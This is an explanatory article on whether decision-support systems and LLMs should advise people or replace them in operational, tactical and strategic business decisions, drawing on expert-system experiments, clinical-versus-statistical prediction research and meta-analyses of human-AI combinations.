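# Decision-Support Systems as Advisers or Replacements in Operational and Strategic Decisions

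## The two roles of a system and the three levels of decision

A decision-support system is software that produces a forecast, a recommendation or a choice for a decision an organisation has to make. One kind, the expert system, applies if-then rules that its builders usually draw from human experts. It was the main form of AI in business until about 2000. Many organisations now use large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can read, write and reason about open-ended problems. An organisation can give any such system an advisory role, in which it recommends and a person decides, or a replacement role, in which its choice takes effect without a person deciding that case.

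Management researchers have argued for decades about which role suits which decision. In *Designing Expert Systems in a Business Environment*, Clifford, Jarke and Lucas (1985) described a program they were building for a life insurer and wondered whether it would support or replace the company's underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price.

Suppose a retail chain sells clothes and household goods. It reorders stock every day. Twice a year it sets a markdown budget, the revenue it will give up by cutting prices to clear unsold goods. On rare occasions, its board considers opening shops in another country. Software can advise on all three decisions, and the retailer could in principle hand any of them over to it entirely.

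### Who decides the case

Whether a system advises or replaces a person depends on whether someone decides the individual case, such as a single order for kettles. If the system proposes 500 kettles and a buyer considers the figure before sending the order, the system has advised and the buyer has decided, even if the buyer changed nothing. If the order goes to the supplier when stock runs low and nobody looks at it, the system has replaced the buyer. The manager who installed the software and set its targets did not decide the order, because that manager never considered it.

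Several common arrangements lie between pure advice and pure replacement. Under approval of each choice, the order waits until a buyer confirms it, which keeps the system in the advisory role. A right to override reverses the default: the order leaves at six o'clock unless the buyer changes or rejects it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, treat this as a basic design question, whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction. An order that leaves because nobody touched it is a replacement decision, while one that the buyer rewrote is the buyer's own. Under review of exceptions, the system sends ordinary orders itself and puts only the odd ones in front of a buyer, such as a tenfold jump in demand for umbrellas. It replaces the buyer for the ordinary orders and advises on the odd ones. (Where the system's own confidence does the sorting,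 the arrangement is selective automation.)

Popular terms for the same range place a person in, on or over a "loop". As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines them, a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall performance. By the test of the single case, a person over the loop has handed the decisions to the system.

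Wilson and colleagues think the "human in the loop" metaphor does more harm than good. They argue that people use it to suggest safety without specifying what the human does or whether it has any effect. They also point out that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, ties certain rights to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so adding a person to the process can take a decision outside those protections.

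A system's formal role can also differ from its role in practice. A buyer who must approve 1,000 orders in an eight-hour day has less than half a minute for each, and approving an order without considering it is hardly a decision. A right to override is of little use to a buyer whose bonus depends on speed, so *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overriding should not harm an employee's career. In interviews with workers, *From Tool to Agent* (2026) found organisations that expected staff to start from the system's recommendation when making professional judgements. In finance, it found systems making decisions that workers then had to explain. Such a system is in the replacement role, even though the customer deals with a person.

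### Six roles, from assistant to automaton

Bader, Edwards, Harris-Jones and Hannaford distinguished six roles for knowledge-based systems in 1988. *Artificial intelligence for decision making in the era of Big Data* (Duan, Edwards and Dwivedi, 2019) lists them as assistant, critic, second opinion, expert consultant, tutor and automaton. The first five advise or teach a human decision-maker, and only the automaton replaces one.

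- **Assistant.** The system does part of the work. It totals last season's unsold stock and drafts a table, and the merchandising manager does the rest. The National Academies, writing about NASA's missions, described expert systems of this kind as helping people think through difficult problems without taking over the whole task.
- **Critic.** The manager writes the budget and the system looks for faults in it, such as too little money for winter coats. As *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes, a critic may identify a problem without having the authority to stop the work.
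- **Second opinion.** The system works out a budget of its own and the manager compares the two.
- **Expert consultant.** The manager brings the question to the system and receives a recommendation, ideally with reasons, before settling on a figure.
- **Tutor.** The system trains someone who will later decide alone. Clifford and colleagues sketched a tutor for underwriters that would generate practice applications and score the trainees' decisions.
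- **Automaton.** The system sets the budget and the figure takes effect.

Some of these roles differ in when the system contributes. A critic responds to a human proposal, whereas a consultant offers a figure before the manager has one, which may pull the manager towards it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment in which people who saw a model's score anchored on it and decided no more accurately than before.

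More recent lists of roles often describe the person instead of the machine, so the same word can mean something different. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rank AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing or running code, by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The consultant is a user whom the agent asks for preferences and feedback while it plans and does the work. According to the summary in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the approver, despite the name, has to act only when the agent meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, so most choices along the way take effect without a person deciding them.

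Feng and colleagues also separate what an agent can do from what its designers let it do alone. They imagine one agent, with the same model and tools, handling a request for research on the economic effects of generative AI at different levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. Two levels up, the agent writes the plan and carries it out, and the user can comment or pause it but cannot take over. The retailer can likewise have a buyer approve orders from a forecasting program good enough to place them by itself, or let a crude program run unattended if a mistake costs little.

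### Operational, tactical and strategic decisions

The usual way of sorting an organisation's decisions comes from Robert Anthony of Harvard, who published it in 1965. Gorry and Scott Morton (1971) quote his three categories in *A Framework for Management Information Systems*. Strategic planning means deciding on the organisation's objectives and on the resources and policies for reaching them. Management control means ensuring that the organisation uses its resources effectively and efficiently towards those objectives. Operational control means ensuring that specific tasks are done effectively and efficiently. Later writers mostly speak of strategic, tactical and operational decisions. Edwards, Duan and Robins (2000) reported in *An analysis of expert systems for business decision making* that expert systems could replace people at the operational and tactical levels but had limitations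 at the strategic level.

Gorry and Scott Morton argued that the levels need different kinds of information. Operational decisions constantly use detailed, accurate figures, mostly from inside the organisation. Strategic planning uses broad, summarised information, much of it from outside, which can be approximate and is needed only occasionally. A company therefore could not build a system for its board by adding up its warehouse records, as many planners of the time hoped. *An experimental validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton framework*, a laboratory study with MBA students, found firm support for the claim that information needs vary in this way, though the students' ability to recognise the differences also depended on their cognitive style and on how the experimenters presented the material.

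The retailer's reordering decisions are operational. As an adviser, a system forecasts sales of each product and proposes a quantity, which a buyer accepts or changes. As a replacement, it places the order itself. If the chain stocks 20,000 products and reorders each about 20 times a year, it places about 400,000 orders a year, or more than 1,000 a day. Mistakes lead to empty shelves or unsold stock within days or weeks, and with so many orders, the effects of a poor rule soon show up in the averages.

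Setting the markdown budget is a tactical decision. An adviser estimates how much stock each department will have left in January and what it would cost to clear, then proposes a total and a split between departments. The merchandising manager sets the figures. A replacement would set them itself, and departments would receive them as limits on their discounts. The decision comes up twice a year. Its result is known when the season ends, some months later, and even then the manager cannot easily tell whether a poor result came from the budget or from a warm winter.

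Entering a new country is a strategic decision. A system acting as an adviser might compare markets, estimate demand, or look for weaknesses in the plan the directors already favour, and the board would then vote. In the replacement role, the system would choose the country, the date and the scale of the investment, and the company would sign leases on that basis. The board may face such a choice once in five or ten years, then wait years for the result, and it never learns how the shops would have done in the country it turned down.

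### Structured and unstructured decisions

In 1960, Herbert Simon classified decisions by how people solve them, on a scale from programmed to nonprogrammed. He called a decision programmed to the extent that it is routine and someone has worked out a definite procedure for it, and nonprogrammed to the extent that it is novel and has no such procedure. Gorry and Scott Morton renamed the ends of this scale structured and unstructured, because they wanted terms tied less to the computer and more to the problem.

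Simon also divided decision-making into three phases. "Intelligence" means noticing that something calls for a decision, "design" means working out possible courses of action, and "choice" means selecting one. A decision is fully structured if all three phases follow a procedure, and semi-structured if only one or two do.

Reordering kettles is fully structured if the retailer knows its demand, delivery times and costs. It notices the problem when stock falls to the reorder point, the number of kettles it will sell while waiting for a delivery. The classic formula for the economic order quantity then gives the size of the order. Suppose the chain sells *D* kettles a year, pays a fixed cost *S* for every order it places, and pays *H* to store one kettle for a year. If it orders *Q* at a time, it places *D*/*Q* orders and holds *Q*/2 kettles on average, so its yearly cost is

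*SD*/*Q* + *HQ*/2.

Larger orders reduce the first term and raise the second. The sum is lowest where the two are equal, at *Q* = √(2*DS*/*H*). With sales of 10,000 kettles a year, £50 per order and £4 to store a kettle for a year, the best order size is 500 kettles, ordered 20 times a year.

No comparable formula exists for deciding whether to enter a country. The directors may disagree about whether the company needs to expand, which countries to consider, and whether to judge them by profit in five years or market share in fifteen.

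These examples tempt one to treat "operational" and "structured" as synonyms. Gorry and Scott Morton kept them apart. They crossed Anthony's levels with Simon's scale and gave examples for every combination:

| Level | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Pricing and shipping a customer's order; reordering high-volume parts | Scheduling jobs on the machines of a workshop |
| Tactical (Anthony's management control) | Explaining why costs differ from the budget; production based on short-term forecasts | Preparing a budget; planning sales up to two years ahead |
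| Strategic | Choosing an oil company's mix of tankers and pipelines; locating a factory | Mergers and acquisitions; new products |

Choosing a fleet commits an oil company to a large investment, but Gorry and Scott Morton expected simulation models to settle the choice because the trade-offs between large tankers, small tankers and pipelines are mainly economic. The location of the warehouse in the retailer's expansion is a similar decision, because a model of transport costs can largely determine it once the board has chosen the country and the towns.

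Routine work can be hard to reduce to procedure. A nurse who triages calls on a medical advice line decides all day how urgently each caller needs care. Protocols cover many calls, but when a caller is vague and frightened, and may be playing down the pain, the nurse has to work out what the problem is before applying any protocol. Wilson and colleagues note that a 2023 British government white paper used triage as an example of AI making recommendations to a human, in contrast to chatbots, which it described as needing little oversight.

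Life insurance is a better-documented case. Clifford and colleagues studied underwriters who together made hundreds of decisions a day. A medical guide assigned points to each condition, and more points meant a higher premium. But the total did not always reflect the risk, and in those cases the underwriters applied rules of judgement. For example, they would reject an unemployed applicant with a history of mental illness, although neither fact scored high by itself. At the other extreme, a committee handled policies worth millions of dollars, and Clifford and colleagues gave up the idea of an expert system for its decisions. They also drew their own grid of decisions by level and structure, and entered a kind of software in every cell except the one for unstructured strategic decisions, where they put a question mark.

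Decisions can also become more structured as people learn more about them. Gorry and Scott Morton recalled that reordering stock had once taken a skilled, well-paid middle manager, whose choices could noticeably affect profits. By 1971, the order-quantity formula did better on average than most human decision makers for standard items. They expected more decisions to become structured, but did not expect managers to run out of work. Their scheme assumes that someone has to understand a decision and write down the procedure before a computer can take it over. An LLM can produce a country-entry plan without anyone having written such a procedure, so software may now be able to attempt a decision even if it is unstructured.

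The level of a decision also does not determine how soon anyone learns whether it was good. The retailer soon sees from full or empty shelves whether its kettle orders were right, but the results of the underwriters' routine decisions could take decades to appear. The insurer had information on how its policies had performed but did not pass it on to the underwriters who had approved them.

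## The view that systems should replace people below the strategic level and advise above it

Edwards, Duan and Robins concluded in 2000 that systems should replace people in decisions below the strategic level but only advise them on strategic ones. On this view, a retailer should let software reorder its kettles and set its markdown budget, but should take only advice from it on entering a new country. Their evidence came partly from an experiment with two expert systems. One ran a company and the other advised people running the same kind of company, so the researchers could compare the two roles within a single domain. The work began as Duan's doctoral research at Aston University, which Edwards and Robins supervised.

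### EXGAME, which ran a company

Duan (1993), in *The use of expert systems for decision making in organizations*, used a business game that simulates a manufacturing company. In such a game, teams, normally of students, each manage a simulated firm. They submit decisions for each period, and a program calculates the results, which also depend on what the rival teams did. Duan used the game because it allowed more control over the experiments than a real organisation would. A real manufacturer would have been unlikely to let an untested program run its factory, and it could not have rerun the same year with different rules.

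The expert system EXGAME ran a simulated company with little human intervention. Duan based its structure on Anthony's three levels of decision and measured its performance against human rivals several times. Duan, Edwards and Robins (1998) reported in *Experiences with EXGAME* that the system could replace human players at the operational level, where it outperformed them, but that replacing human input at the strategic level was impractical.

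"Impractical" refers to a failure to take the person out of the decision, not to EXGAME choosing its own strategies and losing to students who chose better ones. The operational result compares a system with people, while the strategic result is mainly about how hard such a system is to build.

This game had no real expert to supply the rules. To compensate, Duan and her supervisors divided the knowledge base, the system's store of rules and facts, into modules, so that a builder can change the rules for one kind of decision without rewriting the rest. They also developed the rules by what they called "learning by experimentation", and suggested the same approach for other fields that lack an expert.

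This method probably favours operational decisions. In a ten-period game, a builder can test a rule for ordering materials ten times, but a strategy perhaps only once. The retailer likewise places orders every day but rarely expands abroad.

### ADGAME, which advised the players

Duan then used EXGAME as the basis for ADGAME, a system that advises people playing the game. Adding features to EXGAME was not enough, and parts of ADGAME had to be different. *An analysis of expert systems for business decision making at different levels* generalises this result, finding that an advisory system needs a different knowledge base from one that replaces people.

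Advising a decision-maker may be harder than replacing one. A system that runs a company by itself starts each period from a position that its own earlier decisions helped to create, while an adviser may have to help a player who hired too many workers two periods ago and ignored the advice to stop. An adviser may also need to give reasons. A program that places the retailer's orders only has to produce a number, but a buyer who sees the recommended order double will want to know why.

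Edwards had made a related argument in *Expert Systems in management and administration* (1992). Traditionally, an expert system was seen as a closed world, with the program containing everything it needed to solve the problem. Edwards thought this view was usually inadequate for management, where experts, human or artificial, negotiate and interact much more than in technical fields. An expert system for managers would therefore look more like what writers of the time called a decision support system, a term they reserved for software that assists a person.

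Duan judged ADGAME by its users' performance and their opinions of it. The advice helped them make better decisions. They had expected it to save them time, but *An analysis of users' reactions to an expert advisory system* (1995) reports that it did not. A system in the replacement role did make decision-making more efficient.

This difference is a practical argument for the view. Suppose the retailer's buyers spend one minute on each of their 400,000 orders a year. That is more than 6,600 hours, roughly the work of four full-time employees. If an advisory system saves no time, all four are still needed to check orders, and the advice may improve each order by only a few pence. When the directors decide whether to enter a country, a few extra days of their time cost little compared with the investment, so advice that improves the decision can be worthwhile even if it slows them down.

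### How the claim grew

The 1993 thesis reported that an expert system could replace a person at the operational level but had difficulty at the strategic level. It also counted the use of expert systems across the whole simulated company as a success. Neither its abstract nor that of the 1998 article gives a result for the tactical level, although Anthony's scheme includes that level. *An analysis of expert systems for business decision making at different levels* claims that replacement also works there, drawing on what it calls a pilot experiment and a review of many years of commercial use. It divides the roles by level and also concludes that advice can improve decisions only through the people who use it.

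Examples from industry fit the division by level. *Artificial intelligence for decision making in the era of Big Data* reports that the Japanese company Nippon Steel was the first in the world to control a blast furnace, an operational task, with an AI system. It also describes a change in recommender systems, which suggest what to buy or choose. Early ones dealt with major investments such as property and shares, and few people used them. The ones that became central to companies such as Amazon and Netflix handle very large numbers of low-value decisions.

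Companies seem to have used expert systems less than these examples suggest, however. Coakes, Merchant and Lehaney (1997), in *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, surveyed organisations in the United Kingdom and found that they made very little use of expert systems, often in routine roles. This agrees with the view but also weakens the evidence for it, because if companies mostly tried expert systems on routine work, the successes would be in routine work even if the systems could have done more. Reports of systems in use were also rare in one information-management journal. Of the 52 articles substantially about AI that Duan, Edwards and Dwivedi found there, published between 1983 and 2018, 21 described a pilot or proof of concept and only one described a system in actual use.

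*Artificial intelligence for decision making in the era of Big Data* restated the view in 2019. It said that advice can help at all three levels, and that users of advisory systems did not believe they had learned anything from them. It also divided decisions by structure, saying that AI can replace people in structured and semi-structured decisions but should support them in unstructured decisions at the strategic level.

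The two versions lead to the same conclusions about kettles and new countries, but they differ when a strategic decision is structured or an operational one is unstructured. An oil company's choice between tankers and pipelines is strategic but structured. Under the version based on levels, a system should advise on that choice, while under the version based on structure, it may replace the people making it. Scheduling jobs in a workshop is operational but unstructured, so a system should replace people under the first version, but the second doesn't settle whether it should. An organisation that wants to apply the view has to choose between the two versions.

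The restatement also extends a finding about expert systems to AI in general. Duan, Edwards and Dwivedi collected no new data for it, and called on researchers to re-examine the role of AI because the technology had changed so much. They did propose that decision-makers would mostly accept AI as support and not as a replacement. This is a prediction about what managers will tolerate, and it could be true even of decisions that a system would make better on its own.

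### Why rules need fixed meanings

Lee (1983), in *On Information System Semantics*, had already offered a reason why software might run a stockroom and still fail in the boardroom. A journal published the paper in 1985, and the 2019 restatement quotes it. Lee imagined an ideal rule-based system that holds all the facts about an organisation as logical statements and draws conclusions from them. Suppose one of its rules is

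*P*(*x*) → *Q*(*x*),

meaning that anything that is a *P* is also a *Q*. Given the fact *P*(*a*), the system concludes *Q*(*a*). If *P* stands for "lemon" and *Q* for "fruit", the conclusion is true. If *Q* comes to stand for "vegetable", the same rule produces a false conclusion, and the logic itself gives no warning.

Such a system therefore depends on its terms keeping their meanings. Lee argued that in business they do not, because companies must adapt to survive, and adapting changes what their words cover. One of his examples was "automobile", which covers a different range of things each year as competitors bring out new products. The retailer can rely on a fixed meaning for "kettle" when it reorders stock, but a rule about "competitors" written when they were other shops in the same town would overlook a website that ships from abroad.

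A cleverer system might keep its own definitions up to date. Lee considered two ways of defining a term and found problems with both. One is to specify the individual things the term applies to. In formal logic, this requires a domain *D* of individuals and a function *F* that assigns each name to a member of *D* and each property to a subset of *D*. This works well if the members of *D* are known and do not change. But managers spend much of their time on plans, which involve things that do not exist yet. The model then has to cover future times and several possible futures for each plan, and nobody can identify individual customers in a future that may never happen.

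The other way is to define a term by its properties. If we define a lemon as yellow, oval, bumpy and acidic, a yellow lime may fit the definition and a green lemon won't. Chairs are even harder to define this way, since a rocking chair and a beanbag have little in common except that people sit on them.

Lee concluded that meaning is social. A shopper who cannot tell a lemon from a yellow lime can still buy lemons by trusting the supermarket's label. The supermarket relies on a distributor, who relies on the growers, and the chain eventually leads to a botanist with a scientific test. The chain for chairs leads only to manufacturers. If one of them succeeds in selling bags of shredded foam as "pillow chairs", it has changed what a chair is.

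Managers negotiate in this way throughout the day. Lee cited a study by Henry Mintzberg in which senior executives spent about 22% of their time working alone and about 70% in informal meetings and committees. He inferred that integrated rule-based systems would be useful only for activities in which an organisation can keep its meanings stable. For the rest, he recommended software that assists managers, who can supply the changing meanings themselves.

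Whitley (1990), in *Embedding expert systems in semi-formal domains*, supported Lee's diagnosis, observing that developers treated the domains of expert systems as formal and repeatedly had trouble with their informal features. *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), a consultancy report by the Butler Cox Foundation, was more optimistic, presenting expert systems as a way to use computers in decisions whose rules are highly complex and imprecise.

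Lee did not see complexity alone as an obstacle either. His companion paper, *Expert vs. Management Support Systems*, adopts the organisation theorist Jay Galbraith's distinction between complexity, the number of steps of reasoning that a plan requires, and uncertainty, the amount of surprise in the environment. Rules work best when complexity is high and uncertainty is low. For example, a driver can pack a spare tyre in case of a puncture, but would need a new plan after an earthquake.

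In the same paper, Lee warned against the simpler argument that computers cannot replace managers because managers' tasks are unstructured. He pointed out that if a structured decision is one for which somebody has an algorithm, the argument is circular, because it amounts to claiming that computers cannot make decisions nobody has yet programmed them to make. He added that technology often overcomes problems people had thought impossible. This objection applies to the 2019 restatement in terms of structure but not to the argument from changing meanings.

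That argument separates stable decisions from unstable ones, whereas the view it is meant to support separates them by organisational level, which is only a rough guide to stability. For example, a fashion buyer's routine orders involve categories that change every season. Choosing between a tanker and a pipeline is a strategic decision, but those categories stay much the same from one decade to the next.

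Shifting meanings also cannot explain EXGAME's difficulty with strategy, because the program in a business game defines what a product or a sale is, and those definitions stay the same throughout play. Surprise moves by rival teams and the small number of strategies that EXGAME's builders could try are more plausible explanations.

### What the games can establish

EXGAME competed in a single game, and a game has formulas that a builder can discover by trial and error. A system might do well because it has good rules for running a factory or because its rules match the peculiarities of the game's program. Results in a real market depend on customers and competitors who do not follow such formulas.

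The system also competed against students, and beating them at ordering materials does not show that it can do better than a production manager with twenty years' experience. At the strategic level, the weak competition strengthens the result, because the researchers needed human input even against students. But that result comes from a system whose rules people had to work out and write down, a limit that does not apply in the same way to the language models that researchers have since tried in strategy games.

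Two other business-game experiments from the same period help to show how far the results generalise. In *The Use of an Expert System to Develop Strategic Scenarios*, Sackson and Varanelli (1988) replaced one student team at Pace University in New York with an expert system. Their game simulated a refrigeration industry with seven companies and three markets. Every quarter, each company made about 20 kinds of decision, including prices, advertising, raw materials, wages and dividends. The university's management faculty rated the importance of 30 variables and relationships, and the researchers turned these ratings into the system's rules.

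Experience with the game suggested three workable strategies: sell large volumes cheaply, sell a distinctive product at a higher margin, or react to the other companies. Sackson and Varanelli designed a system that would review its results each quarter and keep or change its strategy. But for the first experiment, they removed this choice to simplify testing and had the system follow the reactive strategy throughout.

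The researchers took a game that students had already finished, replaced an average team with the system, and reran seven quarters. The other six companies repeated their recorded decisions. In the first run, the system charged too much in two of the markets, gradually lost its share of them and responded too slowly to competitors. The researchers changed its rules for prices and dividends and started again from the same point. This time its prices were competitive, but it ran short of raw materials and hired and fired workers too quickly, which raised its costs. The researchers corrected the rules behind these problems too, and in the third run the system did better than some of the student companies.

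This moderately supports replacing people in operating decisions. The researchers judged the final rules on the same seven quarters they had used to correct them, so the result may partly reflect tuning to those quarters. The student companies' decisions came from the record, so the companies could not react to the system's prices. A live contest, in which the students would not know that one competitor was a program, had yet to produce results. Despite the paper's title, the experiment did not test strategy, because the system never had to choose one.

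The other experiment, reported in *Use and Effectiveness of an Analogy-Based Expert System*, tested advice. Barton, Rajkumar and Randolph (1990) built a system that searched two semesters of past games for companies in situations like a team's own. It showed the team what those companies had decided and how they had fared. The team could then try similar decisions in a separate simulator before submitting its own.

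Barton and colleagues compared 60 teams that had access to the system during one academic year with 60 teams from the two previous years that had played the same game without it. The teams with the system achieved higher simulated share prices for their companies, both on average over the first six decisions (*p* = .054) and at the end of the game (*p* = .01). The researchers did not assign teams at random, so differences between the year groups could account for some of the improvement.

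Teams relied on the system most at the beginning. On average, they looked at 12 past companies before the first decision, 6 before the second, 3 before the third and fourth, and 1 before the fifth, and they hardly used the system for the last two. Barton and colleagues inferred that it had helped more in the early, strategic phase, when teams were settling on an approach, than later, when they mostly made operating decisions. Players also said that it had shaped their initial strategies, and two winning teams attributed their victories to it.

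The pattern fits the view that systems should advise on strategy, but Barton and colleagues also describe a cause that gives this view less support. At the first decision, every past company had started from the same position as the user's, so any of them was a perfect comparison. As the games went on, close matches became rare. The advice may therefore have lost its value because the records no longer fitted, rather than because the decisions had become operational. A board considering whether to enter a new country is more like a team in the later weeks, since no earlier company has been in quite the same position.

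The experiment also compared advised students only with unadvised ones. About 5 of the 50 companies in the records attracted most of the searches, and these had some of the best results. Barton and colleagues did not have the program copy those companies' strategies without a student team, so the program might have done as well alone.

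## The view that a system should decide wherever it is more accurate

Barton and colleagues never tested whether their program would have done as well without the students. Supporters of a rival view think such a test should settle who decides. They would give a system any decision it makes more accurately than people do, whether the decision concerns kettles or a new country. On this view, the level of a decision matters only so far as it affects how well systems perform.

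The argument has four steps:

1. Decisions rest on predictions of what will happen under each option.
2. In a growing number of tasks, systems predict better than people, or at least more consistently.
3. People who may override a system cannot tell their good overrides from their bad ones.
4. The system should therefore have the final say.

### Formulas against experts

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the evidence that formulas can predict better than experts to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess scored each man by counting how many of 21 facts, such as his age and previous offences, were for or against him. Three prison psychiatrists predicted who would succeed on parole slightly better than the score did, but they were much worse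 at predicting who would fail and left many cases undecided.

In 1943, Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and the student's school record. The counsellors also had personality scores, an eight-page form and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He called a prediction clinical when a person weighs the evidence and reaches a judgement, and statistical when a formula or table combines the evidence. Both methods can use the same evidence, and a formula can even include a nurse's description of a patient as "withdrawn". Meehl credited one study to the clinicians, but its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie. The statistical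 method did as well or better in all the others.

Grove and Meehl later put the total at 136 studies. They treated a difference as meaningful if it was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By this standard, formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. The clinicians never had less information than the formula, and in most studies they had more. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found statistical methods only somewhat more accurate.

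Almost half of the studies in the larger collection are therefore ties. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because formulas usually cost less. Meehl estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula. The studies mostly concern health and human behaviour, with a few on business questions such as which firms will go bankrupt, so they provide little direct evidence about stock or markdown budgets.

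Many clinicians replied that they wanted to change their patients' behaviour, not predict it. Grove and Meehl answered that anyone who picks a treatment expects it to make a good outcome more likely, and that doing nothing is also a choice with expected results. Others said they used both methods. But if a formula predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school has to follow one prediction or the other.

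### Noise

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who won the Nobel Prize in economics, thought that experts lose to formulas largely because they are inconsistent. If the same person judges the same case twice, the answers often differ. He called this variation noise, as distinct from bias, which is error in a consistent direction. Over many judgements, the two combine as

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

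where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average.

Suppose the right order for kettles is always 500. A buyer whose orders average 500, with a standard deviation of 60, has no bias and a mean squared error of 3,600. A crude formula that always orders 470 has a bias of 30 and no noise, so its mean squared error is only 900. The formula is more accurate overall, even though it never gets the order right. Consistency alone is not enough, because a formula that always ordered 400 would have a mean squared error of 10,000, far worse than the buyer's.

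An organisation with several experts has more noise than any one of them. In its review of *Noise*, which Kahneman wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, the Los Angeles Review of Books distinguishes three components. Level noise arises because some judges are more severe on average than others, stable pattern noise because they weigh the features of a case differently, and occasion noise because mood or even the weather affects them. At a life insurer, an applicant's premium could depend on which underwriter opened the file and on what day.

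The main evidence in Kahneman (2019), *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, is a finding about clinicians. Researchers asked clinicians for many predictions, then fitted a simple equation to each clinician's judgements without using the true outcomes. The equation predicted the outcomes better than the clinician it imitated.

An equation fitted to a clinician's judgements can predict outcomes better than the clinician does because it removes noise. Write a judgement as *J* = *M* + *e*, where *M* is the part the equation reproduces and *e* is the remainder. If *e* is pure noise, removing it raises the correlation with the outcome from *r* to *r*/*R*, where *R* is the correlation between the equation's results and the clinician's judgements. For a clinician with *r* = 0.4 and *R* = 0.8, the equation's correlation with the outcome would be 0.5. The remainder may also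 contain insight that the equation cannot capture, and removing that insight lowers accuracy. The equations still did better in the tasks studied, so the accuracy gained by removing noise must have exceeded the accuracy lost with the insight.

Kahneman concluded that one should "replace humans by algorithms whenever possible". Where that is impossible, he wanted people to behave more like algorithms by following a fixed procedure. According to Bloomberg Línea's *AI Will One Day Make Better Decisions than CEOs* (2022), he expected AI to make strategic business decisions too.

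His argument from consistency fits some systems better than others. MIT Sloan reported that he said at a 2018 conference that the big advantage of algorithms was their lack of noise. An order-quantity formula does lack noise, but an LLM may give different answers when asked the same question twice. A company that uses an LLM therefore has to measure the LLM's noise as well as its employees'.

### Does a human with the final say help?

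A buyer who forecasts worse than the system might still improve the system's orders by changing only the bad ones. This depends on how well the buyer can tell which ones are bad. Suppose the system is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and the buyer in 700. Both are right in 600 cases, only the system in 200, only the buyer in 100, and neither in 100. A buyer who always chose correctly in the 300 cases where only one is right would get 900 cases right overall. Tossing a coin in those cases would get 750 right on average, fewer than the system alone. To match the system, the buyer has to choose correctly in two-thirds of them.

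*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mostly concern the advisory role.

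Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the experiments' 370 effect sizes as Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A positive figure below means that the combination did better than what it was compared with.

| Comparison | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
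| Combination against the better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. A company that only compares its staff's performance before and after they receive a system will see the improvement, but not whether the system would have done better alone.

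In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides more naturally, with a person supplying the idea and the AI the routine detail. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Drafting a plan to enter a country would count as a creation task, and voting on the plan as a decision task.

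The largest difference depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Thomas Malone suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits the pattern, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly. The same article lists demand forecasting, the basis of the retailer's reordering, as a task where AI alone beat both people and the combination.

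These results support letting a system make the final decision where it is more accurate, but not removing it where it is less accurate, because people who were better than the AI still gained from its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues also deny that combining people and AI is a bad idea. Only three of their experiments assigned different parts of a task to people and AI in advance, too few to show whether this works better. Results varied widely between experiments, and an organisation will not know whether to expect better or worse results than the average until it has tested its staff and its system separately.

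### Newer experiments, and experiments with feedback

Most of the systems in those experiments were not generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI and found much the same pattern. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). But the combination again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). Fewer than a tenth of the effect sizes came from experiments that had tested the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. When the researchers removed outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

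One earlier result looks less secure in the new data. When people alone outperformed AI alone, adding AI no longer gave them a large advantage. Experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results, but they may also have differed in other ways. AI agents carried out the review, from the search to the extraction of figures. A separate agent rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no errors, but those papers were a small part of the collection.

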